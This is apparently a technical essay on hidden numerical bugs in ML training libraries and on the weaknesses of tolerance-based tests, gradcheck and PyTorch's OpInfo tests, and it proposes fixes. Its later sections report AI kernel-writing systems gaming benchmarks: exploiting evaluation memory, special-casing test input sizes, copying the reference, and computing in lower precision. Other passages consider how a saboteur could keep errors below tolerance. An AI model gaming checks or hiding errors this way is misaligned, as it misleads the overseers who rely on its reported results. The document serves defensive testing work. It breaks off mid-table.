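Limozin and colleagues found a more damaging error in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can run the optimizer on the CPU and copy the gradients there. A change in September 2024 made it copy them only after the first mini-batch. The GPU added up the later gradients correctly, but the optimizer never received them. With eight mini-batches per update, seven-eighths of the examples would have had no effect on the weights. The researchers fixed this by moving one function call so that it ran after every mini-batch.

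They measured the damage by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on about 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. With both bugs present, the model trained with OpenRLHF averaged 48.3 on six tests. Correcting only the averaging bug raised the score to 49.1, and correcting only the copying bug raised it to 53.4. Correcting both raised it to 54.0, close to the 53.8 from verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed.

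Several papers had meanwhile reported that new training methods beat the standard method of fine-tuning a model and then applying reinforcement learning. Some of these comparisons used the faulty software to fine-tune the models for the standard method, but ran the new methods on verl. After the corrections, the standard method scored 57.0 on mathematics, compared with 53.2 for the best new method.

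For that best method, poorly chosen training settings, chiefly a low learning rate, caused the weak comparison, rather than the bugs. When Limozin and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with those settings, the average score was 48.3, the same as with the two bugs, so the score alone wasn't enough to distinguish a programming error from a bad choice of settings. The gradient norm was a better clue because it was far lower than in the other frameworks. An automated test could compare the gradient that reaches the optimizer with the sum of the gradients from all the mini-batches.

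### Seven years of word2vec

Word2vec, released in 2013, represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. One of its two methods, CBOW, predicts a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors. With C surrounding words, each vector contributes 1/C of the average, so its gradient should include the factor 1/C. In *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram*, İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020) showed that the original program and two popular libraries, Gensim and fastText, had left this factor out, so with ten surrounding words, each of their vectors moved ten times too far.

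The update pointed in the wrong direction because the factor varied with the number of surrounding words and did not apply to the vectors of the predicted words, which had correct gradients. A constant factor applied to every vector would only have acted like a higher learning rate. İrsoy and colleagues derive a formula for the angle, assuming that all the gradients are equally large. In a typical case, with five surrounding words and five random wrong words for contrast, the update is about 35 degrees off. It still lowers the loss, which is why the program produced useful vectors.

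The inventors of word2vec and later researchers noticed that CBOW did worse than skip-gram. Most seem to have thought this was a weakness of CBOW itself. On five tests of word similarity and analogy, Gensim's CBOW averaged 64.0 and its skip-gram 66.6, but a corrected CBOW reached 68.9. On two other tasks, vectors from the faulty code did better than the corrected ones, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that the code is right.

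Some users had reported the error to the developers of Gensim and fastText before 2020, and fastText had an option that applied the missing factor, but it was off by default for CBOW. İrsoy and colleagues point out that a standard check would have prevented the bug. The check compares the programmed derivative with one estimated from small changes to the input, as PyTorch's gradcheck does.

### Frozen weights on Apple GPUs

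Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, describes training a small network on a MacBook and finding that the loss stopped falling too early. After days of trying different settings, Simon looked at the weights and saw that one of the two layers had not changed.

The bug was in operations used by Adam, a popular optimizer. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On Apple GPUs, two of the operations computed their results but failed to store them if the array had an unusual layout in memory. The first failure left the average of the squared gradients at zero. That alone would have been obvious, because dividing by almost zero would have changed a weight by about 20 billion. But the second failure discarded the change, so the layer's weights did not change.

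Rounding initially seemed a plausible cause, as it had with gradient accumulation. Training worked when Simon switched to 64-bit numbers, which seemed to confirm a precision problem. But PyTorch doesn't support 64-bit numbers on Apple GPUs, so the switch had also moved the work to the CPU. When Simon ran the 32-bit version on the CPU, it worked too.

PyTorch 2.4 fixed the two operations, but some random-number functions still had the same fault in PyTorch 2.10 on older versions of Apple's operating system. When developers find a bug like this, they can look for related ones by running every operation on arrays with unusual layouts and comparing the results with the CPU's.

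### What survival times can show

These cases show that a numerical error can survive for years in popular software, but not how likely that is, because known lifetimes leave out both the shortest and the longest. *A small MPS debugging story*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes a change that developers reverted because tests gave wrong numbers on Apple GPUs. Collections of user-reported bugs rarely include errors caught this early. At the other extreme, errors that nobody has found have no known lifetime. These included 23 in the PyTorch compiler until Li and colleagues looked for them.

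Errors can also persist long after someone discovers them. Someone noticed the gradient-accumulation error three years before it was fixed, and users reported the word2vec error, but the default stayed the same. Deliberate sabotage could lengthen this delay, because the patch's author might be the one who answers the report and could blame rounding. Projects can reduce that risk by having someone other than the author investigate and by adding a test that reproduces the reported difference.

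Deliberate errors might last longer than accidental ones, because an attacker could look for code that the tests barely cover. But accidental errors often survive because few people run the affected code, and sabotage there would achieve little. At least 38 of the 116 compiler bugs required unusual settings, extreme values or other rare conditions. Similarly, an error that occurs only on MacBooks wouldn't affect the training of the largest models, because their developers don't train them on MacBooks.

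The gradient-accumulation and word2vec errors don't fit that explanation, because they were in heavily used code. They survived because training still worked and nobody knew how much better the result should have been. Larger effects are easier to notice. Li and colleagues mention a compiler bug that kept the open language model OLMo from converging, and developers traced the failure to its cause. An attacker who targets heavily used code would therefore probably have to keep the damage small.

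Limozin and colleagues recommend checking results across independently written frameworks, which would expose many errors of this kind. After the corrections, OpenRLHF and verl differed by only 0.2 points, so the original gap of more than five points would have stood out. Final scores are too coarse to reveal smaller errors, though. Correcting only the average raised the score by 0.8 points, about as much as scores varied between runs with different random seeds. To catch an error of that size, developers would have to compare gradients from a single training step, using the same weights and examples in both frameworks.

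## What errors do tolerance-based tests let through?

Two correct frameworks seldom compute identical gradients, because they add numbers in different orders. A comparison between them therefore needs a tolerance, and any error smaller than the tolerance gets through. As the forum thread *What is `atol` and `rtol` in `torch.isclose()`* explains, PyTorch treats an output a as equal to a reference value b if

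|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance, which is the same for every value, and rtol is the relative tolerance, a fraction of the reference value. PyTorch sets both according to the number format unless the test overrides them. The defaults for integers are zero, so integers have to match exactly.

| Format | rtol | atol | Largest accepted difference when b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
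| fp64 (64-bit) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000002 |
| fp32 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0000113 |
| fp16 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00101 |
| bf16 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01601 |

The absolute tolerance matters most for small numbers. In fp32, it is larger than the relative tolerance whenever the reference value is below about 7.7 in magnitude, and if the reference is below 10⁻⁵, an output of zero passes. Individual gradients can easily be that small.

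### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found this problem in KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks in which an AI model rewrites PyTorch code as a faster GPU kernel. KernelBench sets both tolerances to 0.01 for bf16. On 4 of the 60 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues examined, every correct output was smaller than 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed.

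One of the four tasks was softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row had 393,216 numbers, so a typical fraction was about 0.0000025. An AI-written kernel applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The individual fractions were only about 0.001, so the errors fell within the test's tolerance and the kernel passed. Agarwal and colleagues regarded it as their best result for two days. Another kernel filled in just 0.3% of the output. They investigated it only because its apparent 283-fold speedup was physically impossible.

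PyTorch's default atol of 10⁻⁵ would have rejected the first of these kernels, but it would still have accepted a softmax output of all zeros. A better test divides the error by the size of the reference output, so wrong answers fail even when the values are very small. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend checking how much of the output the kernel fills in and whether known properties of the operation hold, such as softmax rows summing to 1. Any one of these checks would have caught both kernels.

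Some tests have a more basic flaw, which is that their correct output is the same for every input. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is always zero. One of them performs several operations, then replaces every positive number with zero, and then every negative number, so errors in the earlier operations don't affect the result. A project can find such tests by running the reference implementation on several inputs and checking whether its output changes.

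### Why tolerances have to be loose

The default tolerances are meant to allow only for rounding error, according to a blog post by drisspg (2025). But the amount of rounding error depends on the operation. Adding N numbers takes N − 1 additions, each of which may round. If the errors are equally likely to go up or down, they partly cancel, and the typical total error grows in proportion to √N. If they all go the same way, it grows in proportion to N.

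Zhang and colleagues assume an error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per addition in fp32, which gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a sum of a million numbers. They estimate that the error could reach 6 × 10⁻⁴ in a kernel with several such sums in a row. A correct kernel's error could therefore be well above PyTorch's default limit. Coarser formats need even looser limits. Near 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 65,536 times as far apart as neighbouring fp32 numbers, so rounding the final result to bf16 can change it by 0.4% even if the kernel did everything else in fp32.

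For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues set the fp32 tolerance in their version of the benchmark to 10⁻³ instead of KernelBench's 10⁻⁴. With the stricter 10⁻⁴ tolerance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 83% of single-operation tasks instead of 99%, and the open model Kimi K2.6 solved 72% instead of 96%. They attribute the difference to the rejection of correct kernels with long sums. That probably explains most of the rejections, but the percentages alone don't show how many of the rejected kernels were correct and how many were subtly wrong.

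The wider limit can also let reduced-precision calculations pass. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 problems taken from real AI models, reports that its checks rejected 589 AI-generated submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming the evaluation. The most common method, used in 259 submissions, was to calculate in a lower precision such as fp16 and convert the result back to fp32. Rounding a number near 1 to fp16 changes it by at most about 0.0005. An error of that size is within 10⁻³ but far outside PyTorch's default limit for fp32.

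A single fixed tolerance can't both accept every correct long sum and reject every loss of precision. Reviewers can instead compute a reference in higher precision, such as fp64, and measure the old and new kernels' errors against it. If the old kernel is typically off by 10⁻⁶ and the new one by 3 × 10⁻⁴, the new kernel has lost precision, even though both would pass at a tolerance of 10⁻³.

A test can also use a tolerance measured for its specific operation instead of a general one. *SOL-ExecBench* sets the tolerances for its fp32 and bf16 problems by running the reference many times on random inputs, finding the absolute tolerance it needs, and adding 25%. This way, a sum of ten numbers doesn't get the looser tolerance that a sum of a million needs.

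### Bias and noise

Two errors of the same size can have very different effects. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻³ and a correct kernel makes independent rounding errors with mean zero and standard deviation 10⁻⁴. A flawed kernel makes the same rounding errors but also adds 10⁻⁴ to every output. Both kernels pass, because even the flawed one would exceed the tolerance only if a rounding error were more than nine standard deviations above the mean.

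The average of n independent errors has a standard deviation of

σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of a single error. Over a million outputs, the correct kernel's mean error is therefore typically about 10⁻⁷. The flawed kernel's mean error stays at about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times larger, because averaging doesn't shrink a constant. A test that also limited the mean error to 10⁻⁶ would reject the flawed kernel and almost never reject the correct one. This costs very little, since the test has already calculated all the individual errors.

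The same arithmetic makes bias more dangerous in training. If each of 10,000 updates moved a weight by the full error, independent errors would typically add up to 0.01, while the constant bias would add up to 1. Real training usually limits the damage, because the gradient changes as the weight moves. Suppose the correct gradient is h(w − w*), where w* is the best value of the weight and h measures how sharply the loss curves around it. With a constant bias δ, the computed gradient is

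h(w − w*) + δ

This is zero at w = w* − δ/h, so the weight settles at the wrong value instead of drifting forever. The flatter the loss, the further that value is from w*. Independent errors would make the weight fluctuate around w*.

A limit on the mean error also has weaknesses. Ordinary rounding can be biased. For example, adding 0.001 to a bf16 weight of 1 loses the update every time. The limit should therefore be based on the existing kernel's mean error, measured against an fp64 reference. Systematic errors can also cancel in the average. If every output is 0.01% too small in magnitude, positive outputs are too low and negative ones too high, so the mean error may be close to zero. Comparing the outputs' mean absolute value with the reference's catches this.

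### InstanceNorm in numbers

The wrong sign in FlagGems' InstanceNorm is a real example of a bias below the tolerance. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the kernel recovers 1.00002, which is too high by 2ε.

The kernel uses this value to update a running average of the variance. Suppose the average starts at 1 and each new value has a weight of 0.1. After one update, the average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.00002 = 1.000002

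instead of 1. The error is 2 × 10⁻⁶, and PyTorch's default limit for fp32 is 1.13 × 10⁻⁵, more than five times as large. The kernel passes comfortably.

Repeating the update would expose the bug without any change to the tolerance. After k updates with the same variance, the error is

2 × 10⁻⁵ × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

which just exceeds the limit at the eighth update and reaches about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ by the twentieth. Any operation that carries a value from one step to the next deserves a test of this kind.

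Vu and Tan warn that such an error can compound over millions of training steps and eventually make training fail. This bug seems less dangerous because the error in the running average levels off at 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the true variance is 1, normalizing with the faulty average makes the outputs only 0.001% too small. But if the true variance is as small as ε, the running average approaches 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, and the outputs become about 29% too small. A test with nearly constant inputs, which have a tiny variance, would therefore clearly reveal the error.

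### What testing missed in 23 libraries

Vu and Tan used RACER, which compares formulas instead of sampled numbers, to check 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects. They found 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown. By publication, the libraries' maintainers or independent contributors had confirmed 41 of those 76.

They sorted the bugs into five groups by the main reason a test could miss them. Four groups correspond to blind spots of differential testing, and the fifth holds the rest. They also worked out which bugs an ideal differential tester could find, and ran Nvidia's compute-sanitizer, a tool that monitors a kernel's memory use as it runs.

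| Why a test can miss the bug | Bugs | Example | Found by an ideal tester | Found by compute-sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a rare input value triggers it | 7 | A function that should turn 0.5 into 0 leaves it unchanged | 7 | 0 |
| The result depends on conditions the test never varies | 11 | A sum starts from whatever number is already in memory | 0 | 4 |
| The kernel writes outside the output | 6 | A kernel writes 4,096 numbers for an output of 64 | 0 | 3 |
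| The error is below the tolerance | 6 | InstanceNorm adds ε instead of subtracting it | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | A kernel that encodes word positions combines the wrong pairs of numbers | 40 | 11 |
| Total | 82 | | 47 | 18 |

Vu and Tan judged each of the 82 bugs separately and concluded that even an ideal tester would catch only 47 of them, or 57%. This hypothetical tester has unlimited computing time, an independent reference implementation and the right settings to trigger each bug, and it tries every possible input.

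The 57% comes from a collection that contains only bugs RACER helped to find in published code, so it isn't a general catch rate for differential testing. The collection leaves out losses of precision, which RACER ignores by design, and every bug that a developer's tests caught before release. The figure does show that some kinds of bug would go undetected however many inputs a test tried.

The 40 bugs in the last group may matter most to a library's developers, since an ordinary comparison would have found them. Some existing tests didn't run the faulty code, some made no comparison, and some used a reference that contained the same faulty logic. A shared error can be accidental, but someone who supplies both the kernel and its reference could also introduce it deliberately. Someone other than the patch's author should therefore write the reference or choose an established one.

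Catching the rare-input bugs requires testing boundary values. Hardshrink, the function in the table's first example, replaces numbers close to zero with zero. With the default threshold of 0.5, the correct version also replaces 0.5, but the version in the attorch library does not. A random test is very unlikely to produce exactly 0.5. A better test includes every threshold in the code or documentation, along with the nearest numbers on either side. Some other bugs in this group appear only with special labels that tell a loss function to ignore an example, so the inputs should include those too.

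Filling memory before a test exposes some errors in another group. In the second example, a kernel in Triton-distributed adds partial sums to a memory location that was never set to zero. The answer is right if the location happens to contain zero during the test, and otherwise it is off by whatever value was there. A test can catch this by filling the output's memory with NaN ("not a number") before the kernel runs. Adding anything to NaN gives NaN, so the comparison fails. It also fails wherever the kernel fails to write a result. The group also includes bugs that depend on how an array is arranged in memory or on settings the tests leave unchanged, and tests must vary the arrangements and settings to find them.

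A test can catch writes outside the output by reserving extra memory on both sides, filling it with a known pattern, and checking afterwards that the pattern is intact. In the third example, from the library flash-linear-attention, the kernel computes all 64 outputs correctly and then overwrites the next 4,032 places in memory, which may belong to another array. Compute-sanitizer found only half of the bugs in this group. One likely reason is that PyTorch reserves large blocks of memory and divides them among many arrays, so a write beyond one array can still land in memory the program is allowed to use.

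Compute-sanitizer detected at least 14 bugs that the ideal tester would miss, including seven in which a kernel read past the end of its input. Together, the two methods would catch at least 61 of the 82 bugs. Most of the rest depend on conditions the tests never vary or cause errors smaller than the tolerance. Another four are data races, in which the result depends on which thread acts first.

### When optimization finds the gaps

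A weak test can let through a wrong kernel even when nobody plans an attack. An AI system that tries many versions and keeps the fastest one that passes will sometimes keep one that skips some of the required computation.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made some PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside analysts couldn't verify the speedups. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

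*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the benchmark, describes one way leftover memory can defeat a check. The evaluation code runs the reference implementation, which leaves the correct answer in memory. If the new kernel is then given the same memory for its output, it can do nothing and still pass. Filling the output with NaN first, as for the Triton-distributed bug, would prevent this. *Kevin* (2025) describes a simpler trick. A model being trained to write GPU kernels copied the reference implementation instead of writing its own, so the researchers added strict rule-based checks to stop it.

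Sakana's researchers later published a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that their improved system made KernelBench operations 3.13 times faster on average, but only 1.49 times faster after they removed unsuitable tasks. Some of those tasks had outputs that were all between −0.01 and 0.01, or that barely changed with the input. But most were compared against a needlessly slow PyTorch version, so the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 doesn't measure how many kernels were wrong.

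Zhang and colleagues provide clearer examples of wrong kernels that passed. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, but KernelBench tested it with random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the size of the test input and returned the input unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. The kernel computed ReLU properly for inputs of other sizes, so a test that varied only the size would have missed the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues kept the size and repeated the test with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the ReLU kernel failed on the negative inputs.

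The extra inputs also revealed a mistake that human programmers make, which is to compute the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. In exact arithmetic, this equals the average squared distance from the mean, and it is faster because the kernel needs to read the data only once. But when the two numbers are large and nearly equal, subtracting them cancels most of the correct digits. One AI-written kernel that used this formula was accurate to within 10⁻⁴ on the standard inputs, but its largest error was 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger. A reviewer could easily accept such a change as a sensible optimization.

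Some wrong kernels passed even these tests. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models examine the 453 kernels that passed and were faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged six of them, and the researchers concluded that four were wrong. Four is probably an undercount, because one model alone flagged eight more kernels that used incorrect algebra but gave results within the tolerance.

One of the four, written by Kimi K2.6, shows how averaging can hide a large mistake. The task was to calculate a loss from a 32,768 × 32,768 table of predictions and 32,768 labels, each +1 or −1. Each label belonged to a column, but the kernel applied it to a row. Almost every later step used the wrong label about half the time. But the final answer was an average over about a billion entries, and the predictions and labels were random, so the right and wrong averages were nearly the same.

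For random predictions between 0 and 1 in a table with N rows and N columns, the typical difference between the two averages is about

1 / (√6 × N)

With N = 32,768, the difference is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 80 times smaller than the tolerance of 10⁻³. PyTorch's default tolerance is stricter, but the difference is close enough to it that the kernel would still pass more often than not. With N = 4, the difference would typically be about 0.1, so a small table is the better test here. Checking the individual losses before averaging them would catch the error at any size.

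Another of the four replaced the reference LSTM's random starting values with zeros. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. By the end of a 512-step sequence, the starting values had so little influence that the output was within the tolerance. Comparing the network's state after the first few steps would have shown the difference.

Zhang and colleagues corrected all four kernels by asking the models to rewrite them without seeing the test inputs. Human contributors can usually read a project's tests, so a project could instead generate extra test inputs only after someone submits a patch. Random values alone wouldn't be enough, since the loss kernel passed on them. The inputs should also differ in size, sign and pattern.

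Similar problems occur in live competitions. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* reports that in three contests to write faster kernels for AMD's GPUs, the share of submissions that exploited the evaluation fell from 3.45% to 0.37% after the researchers added checks that combined fixed rules, a test for physically impossible speeds, and an AI reviewer. The rates count only recognised exploits, and participants may have changed their behaviour for other reasons, so the checks may not explain the whole drop.

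The models were trying to write fast kernels, and several of their mistakes attracted attention because the kernels were impossibly fast. The LSTM kernel, though, was only 2% faster than the original. A saboteur trying to damage training could submit an equally modest improvement, so a believable speed is weak evidence that a kernel is correct.

### Approving a looser tolerance

All of these numerical checks depend on limits that somebody can edit. PyTorch's comparison function accepts different tolerances for each call, which is reasonable because operations differ so much. But raising the fp32 relative tolerance from its default to 10⁻³ allows errors about 90 times larger in values near 1. This change appears in a diff as one edited number, and a contributor can justify it by saying that the new kernel adds in a different order, which may well be true.

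Someone who didn't write the kernel should approve any looser tolerance separately and ask for measurements, such as the mean and maximum errors of the old and new kernels against an fp64 reference on the same inputs. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.testing._comparison* offers a precedent, with a comment beside the default tolerances that links to an analysis of errors logged from the project's own tests. The new limit should apply only to the operation and input sizes that need it, so that unrelated tests stay strict.

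A tolerance can become looser without anyone editing it. When the output and the reference have different formats, PyTorch uses the larger of the two default tolerances. If a kernel that should return fp32 returns bf16, the relative tolerance rises from 0.0000013 to 0.016. The test should check the output's format before comparing values.

Before approving a change, the reviewer can also run the old kernel with the old tolerance. If it still passes on the same inputs, the new kernel is less accurate and the test hasn't become unreliable. The author of the change then has to explain why the speedup is worth the lost accuracy.

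## What do PyTorch's gradient and operator tests check?

PyTorch's gradcheck estimates a function's derivative from the function itself and compares the estimate with the derivative the programmer wrote. It can therefore catch a wrong derivative that was copied from an old kernel to a new one, which comparing the two kernels would miss. To run gradcheck and other tests systematically, PyTorch keeps a database called OpInfo, which describes each operator (such as matrix multiplication) and supplies inputs for testing it.

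### The derivative of x³

Gradcheck moves the input a small step ε in each direction and divides the change in the output by the distance between the two points. PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) gives the formula, known as a central difference:

(f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) / 2ε

For f(x) = x³ at x = 2, the correct derivative is 3x² = 12. With the default ε of 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 12 + ε², or 12.000000000001.

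Gradcheck then compares the two numbers using an absolute and a relative tolerance, like PyTorch's other comparisons. The defaults in PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck* are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, so the largest accepted difference at x = 2 is

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 12 = 0.01201

| Programmed derivative at x = 2 | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | Passes |
| 12.006 | 0.05% | Passes |
| 12.012 | 0.1% | Just passes |
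| 12.024 | 0.2% | Fails |
| 4 (x² instead of 3x²) | 67% | Fails |

Gradcheck therefore catches a forgotten factor, like the one missing from word2vec, but it accepts scaling errors of up to 0.1%. Such an error is a bias, so averaging over many steps wouldn't remove it.

For smooth functions like this one, the tolerance can be much tighter. In double precision (fp64), rounding changes the estimate at x = 2 by less than 10⁻⁸. A reviewer could lower the relative tolerance to 10⁻⁶ and the absolute tolerance to 10⁻⁸, which would reject errors above about 0.000012 and still accept the correct derivative. Functions with very large outputs need looser tolerances, because gradcheck subtracts two nearly equal outputs, whose rounding errors grow with their size.

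That subtraction is also why gradcheck needs double precision. In fp32, 2 ± 0.000001 rounds to about 2 ± 0.00000095. The outputs then differ by less than they should, but gradcheck still divides by 0.000002, so it gets an estimate of about 11.44 and rejects the correct derivative. In bf16, both shifted inputs round to 2, so the estimate is zero.

Whether the test catches an error also depends on x. At x = 0.001, the correct derivative is 0.000003, which is smaller than the default absolute tolerance, so code that returned a derivative of zero would pass. Testing at larger values as well, or lowering the absolute tolerance, would expose the error.

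Gradcheck doesn't check whether the function is the one the programmer meant to write. If a programmer computed x⁴ by mistake and gave its derivative as 4x³, the test would pass because the derivative matches the function. To catch this mistake, another test has to compare the function's output with that of a reference implementation.

Gradcheck is also unreliable where a function has a corner. ReLU, for example, has a slope of 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. At zero, the central difference gives 0.5, but programmers usually define the gradient as 0 or 1. The test inputs therefore have to avoid such points, and a separate test should check the gradient there against the expected value.

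### Functions with many inputs

A function with N inputs and M outputs has M × N derivatives, which form a table called the Jacobian matrix. Gradcheck changes one input at a time to estimate the matrix column by column, which takes 2N runs of the function. It also runs the backward pass once for each output to get the programmed derivatives row by row. It then compares the two matrices element by element.

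This takes a long time for large arrays, so PyTorch added a fast mode that compares a single number from each matrix. It picks a random vector u with one entry for each input and a random vector v with one entry for each output, and computes

vᵀJu

where J is the Jacobian matrix. This is a weighted sum of all the derivatives, in which the derivative of output i with respect to input j has the weight vᵢuⱼ. Two runs of the function are enough for the estimate, because gradcheck can move all the inputs at once in the direction u. A single backward pass gives vᵀJ, which gradcheck then multiplies by u.

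PyTorch's *Implement faster gradcheck but not enabled for most things*, which introduced fast mode, includes an example with four inputs and four outputs. The correct matrix of derivatives has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but the backward pass adds 0.01 to all 16 entries. Fast mode gets 0.9195 from the estimate and 0.9389 from the backward pass. The difference is about 20 times the limit, so fast mode rejects the derivative. Gradcheck then repeats the calculation in slow mode and prints both matrices, so the developer can see which entries are wrong.

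According to PyTorch, the single number represents the matrix well enough to catch any discrepancy. That is reasonable for errors that affect most of the matrix, such as a wrong factor in the formula, but a small error in one entry can disappear in the sum. Suppose each of 100 outputs is the sum of the same 100 inputs, so all 10,000 derivatives are 1. Slow mode would reject any derivative that is wrong by more than 0.00101. Fast mode applies the tolerance to the weighted sum of all 10,000, and one derivative has about a ten-thousandth of the total weight, so it would typically have to be wrong by about 10 to fail the test.

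Code that mishandles the last element of an array could cause an error confined to a few entries. With three inputs and three outputs, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.009 instead of 10, so small test arrays help a lot. Slow mode on a small array is even better, and reviewers can ask for it whenever a patch changes a derivative.

PyTorch's own tests use fast mode by default for most operators. To keep the stricter slow mode in use, PyTorch's *Add new scheduled job to circle-ci workflow* set up a job that ran it three times a day. The job later began skipping nearly all of its tests, and at first no one noticed. According to PyTorch's *Reenable slow gradcheck and make it pass*, this went on "for a while" and hid the fact that some tests would have failed and that the whole set took more than ten hours.

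The developers got the slow job working again partly by moving more than 20 failing tests to fast mode only, including tests of powers and products, and they opened an issue to investigate the failures. They also moved many tests that took too long to fast mode only, and made some inputs smaller. PyTorch's *Split out forward AD tests from test_ops_gradients and reenable slow gradcheck CI* describes another repair, which was needed later because of timeouts. A job that reports how many tests it ran, and fails when the number drops sharply, would have revealed the skipped tests much sooner.

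The ten hours were for all operators together. The slowest single test in the developers' list took 919 seconds, or about 15 minutes, so it is practical to run slow mode on just the operators a patch changes.

### Second derivatives and results that vary

Some methods need the derivative of a gradient, which gradgradcheck tests by running gradcheck on the backward pass. For x³, the backward pass receives a number v from the next stage of the calculation and returns 3x²v. Its derivative is 6xv with respect to x and 3x² with respect to v. At x = 2 and v = 1, both are 12, and gradgradcheck compares each with a separate central-difference estimate.

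Gradgradcheck can't replace gradcheck. Suppose the backward pass for x³ returned 3.1x²v instead of 3x²v, where v is the incoming gradient. PyTorch could still differentiate that formula correctly, getting 6.2xv with respect to x and 3.1x² with respect to v. Gradgradcheck would pass because these derivatives match the faulty backward pass, but gradcheck would fail because the first derivative is more than 3% too large.

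Gradcheck also checks whether gradients change from run to run. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.gradcheck* shows that gradcheck computes the programmed derivatives twice from the same inputs and by default requires the results to match exactly. Some correct GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, so this requirement made certain tests fail at random. The developers therefore added nondet_tol, a setting for the largest difference allowed between the two runs, according to PyTorch's *Allow nondet_tol for nondeterminism in gradcheck and gradgradcheck*.

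Raising nondet_tol makes the test less sensitive to results that vary between runs, but doesn't loosen the comparison with the central-difference estimate. Two runs are a weak test for such variation at any tolerance. If a data race changes the gradient in one run out of 100, the two runs would differ in only about 2% of tests. Repeating the backward pass 300 times would reveal the race about 95% of the time.

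Varying results are a bigger problem for second derivatives, because the central difference divides by 2ε. If two gradients differ by 10⁻¹⁰ only because their terms were added in a different order, the estimated second derivative changes by 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is five times the default absolute tolerance.

### From an OpInfo entry to a pull request

For example, the OpInfo entry for matmul, PyTorch's matrix multiplication operator, lists the number formats that matmul supports on each type of device and names a function that creates sample inputs. An entry can also name a reference implementation, usually from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Other settings skip particular tests or change their tolerances.

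PyTorch's developers write a template for testing a property, and PyTorch combines it with the OpInfo entries to generate a test for each suitable operator, device and format. One example from PyTorch is test_variant_consistency_eager_torch_matmul_cuda_float32, which checks that the different ways of calling matmul agree on an Nvidia GPU in fp32. In an older version of the test file, the developers limit this template to fp32 and the matching format for complex numbers, and note that they do so to save time.

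The gradient tests come from another template, in PyTorch's *test_ops_gradients.py*. Suppose the sample inputs are a 5 × 10 matrix A and a 10 × 5 matrix B, with the product Y = AB. If V contains the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, the backward pass should return

VBᵀ for A, and AᵀV for B

With 100 input numbers and 25 outputs, slow mode runs matmul 200 times and compares 2,500 derivatives. Fast mode runs it four times and compares one number for each input matrix. Ruberry, a PyTorch developer, extended these tests to every input that needs a gradient, so an error in the formula for B can't go unnoticed just because the formula for A is right.

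Other templates check that matmul gives the same results when its inputs have unusual memory layouts, and that it supports the formats listed in its entry. If the entry names a reference implementation, PyTorch also compares matmul's outputs with that implementation's. The file that defines OpInfo, `torch/testing/_internal/opinfo/core.py`, includes a warning that "what's not necessarily tested is that the operator works as expected". Developers usually have to write extra tests for that. The main exceptions are operators that treat each number separately, such as addition, because PyTorch compares their results with NumPy's on a wide range of values.

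When a contributor opens a pull request (a proposed change on the code-hosting site GitHub), PyTorch runs a selection of its tests. An older description from PyTorch lists three sets of tests: a basic set that runs on every pull request, a more resource-intensive set that normally runs only on the main version of the code, and a subset of the second set that runs every few hours. A maintainer adds in the forum thread *About PyTorch CI* that changes to certain files trigger extra tests.

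PyTorch's *Move pull and trunk slow tests to periodic* proposed moving some slow tests out of the pull-request runs, partly because their results closely matched those of the ordinary tests, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. That is good evidence about everyday failures, but a deliberate error could be one that only the slow tests catch. A maintainer can request the relevant slow tests before merging a patch to numerical code.

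### What the generated tests leave out

The table lists six areas where passing these tests is weak evidence that the code is right.

| Area | Evidence of a gap | Test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision backward passes | The generated gradient tests run only in double precision | Compare bf16 gradients with double-precision ones (proposed) |
| Very large arrays | The standard test sizes are 3 to 20 numbers per dimension | Test sizes just above each limit in the kernel (proposed) |
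| Compiled or fused operators | Li and colleagues found 116 silent compiler bugs | Run existing tests with compilation, and altered versions from AlignGuard (existing) |
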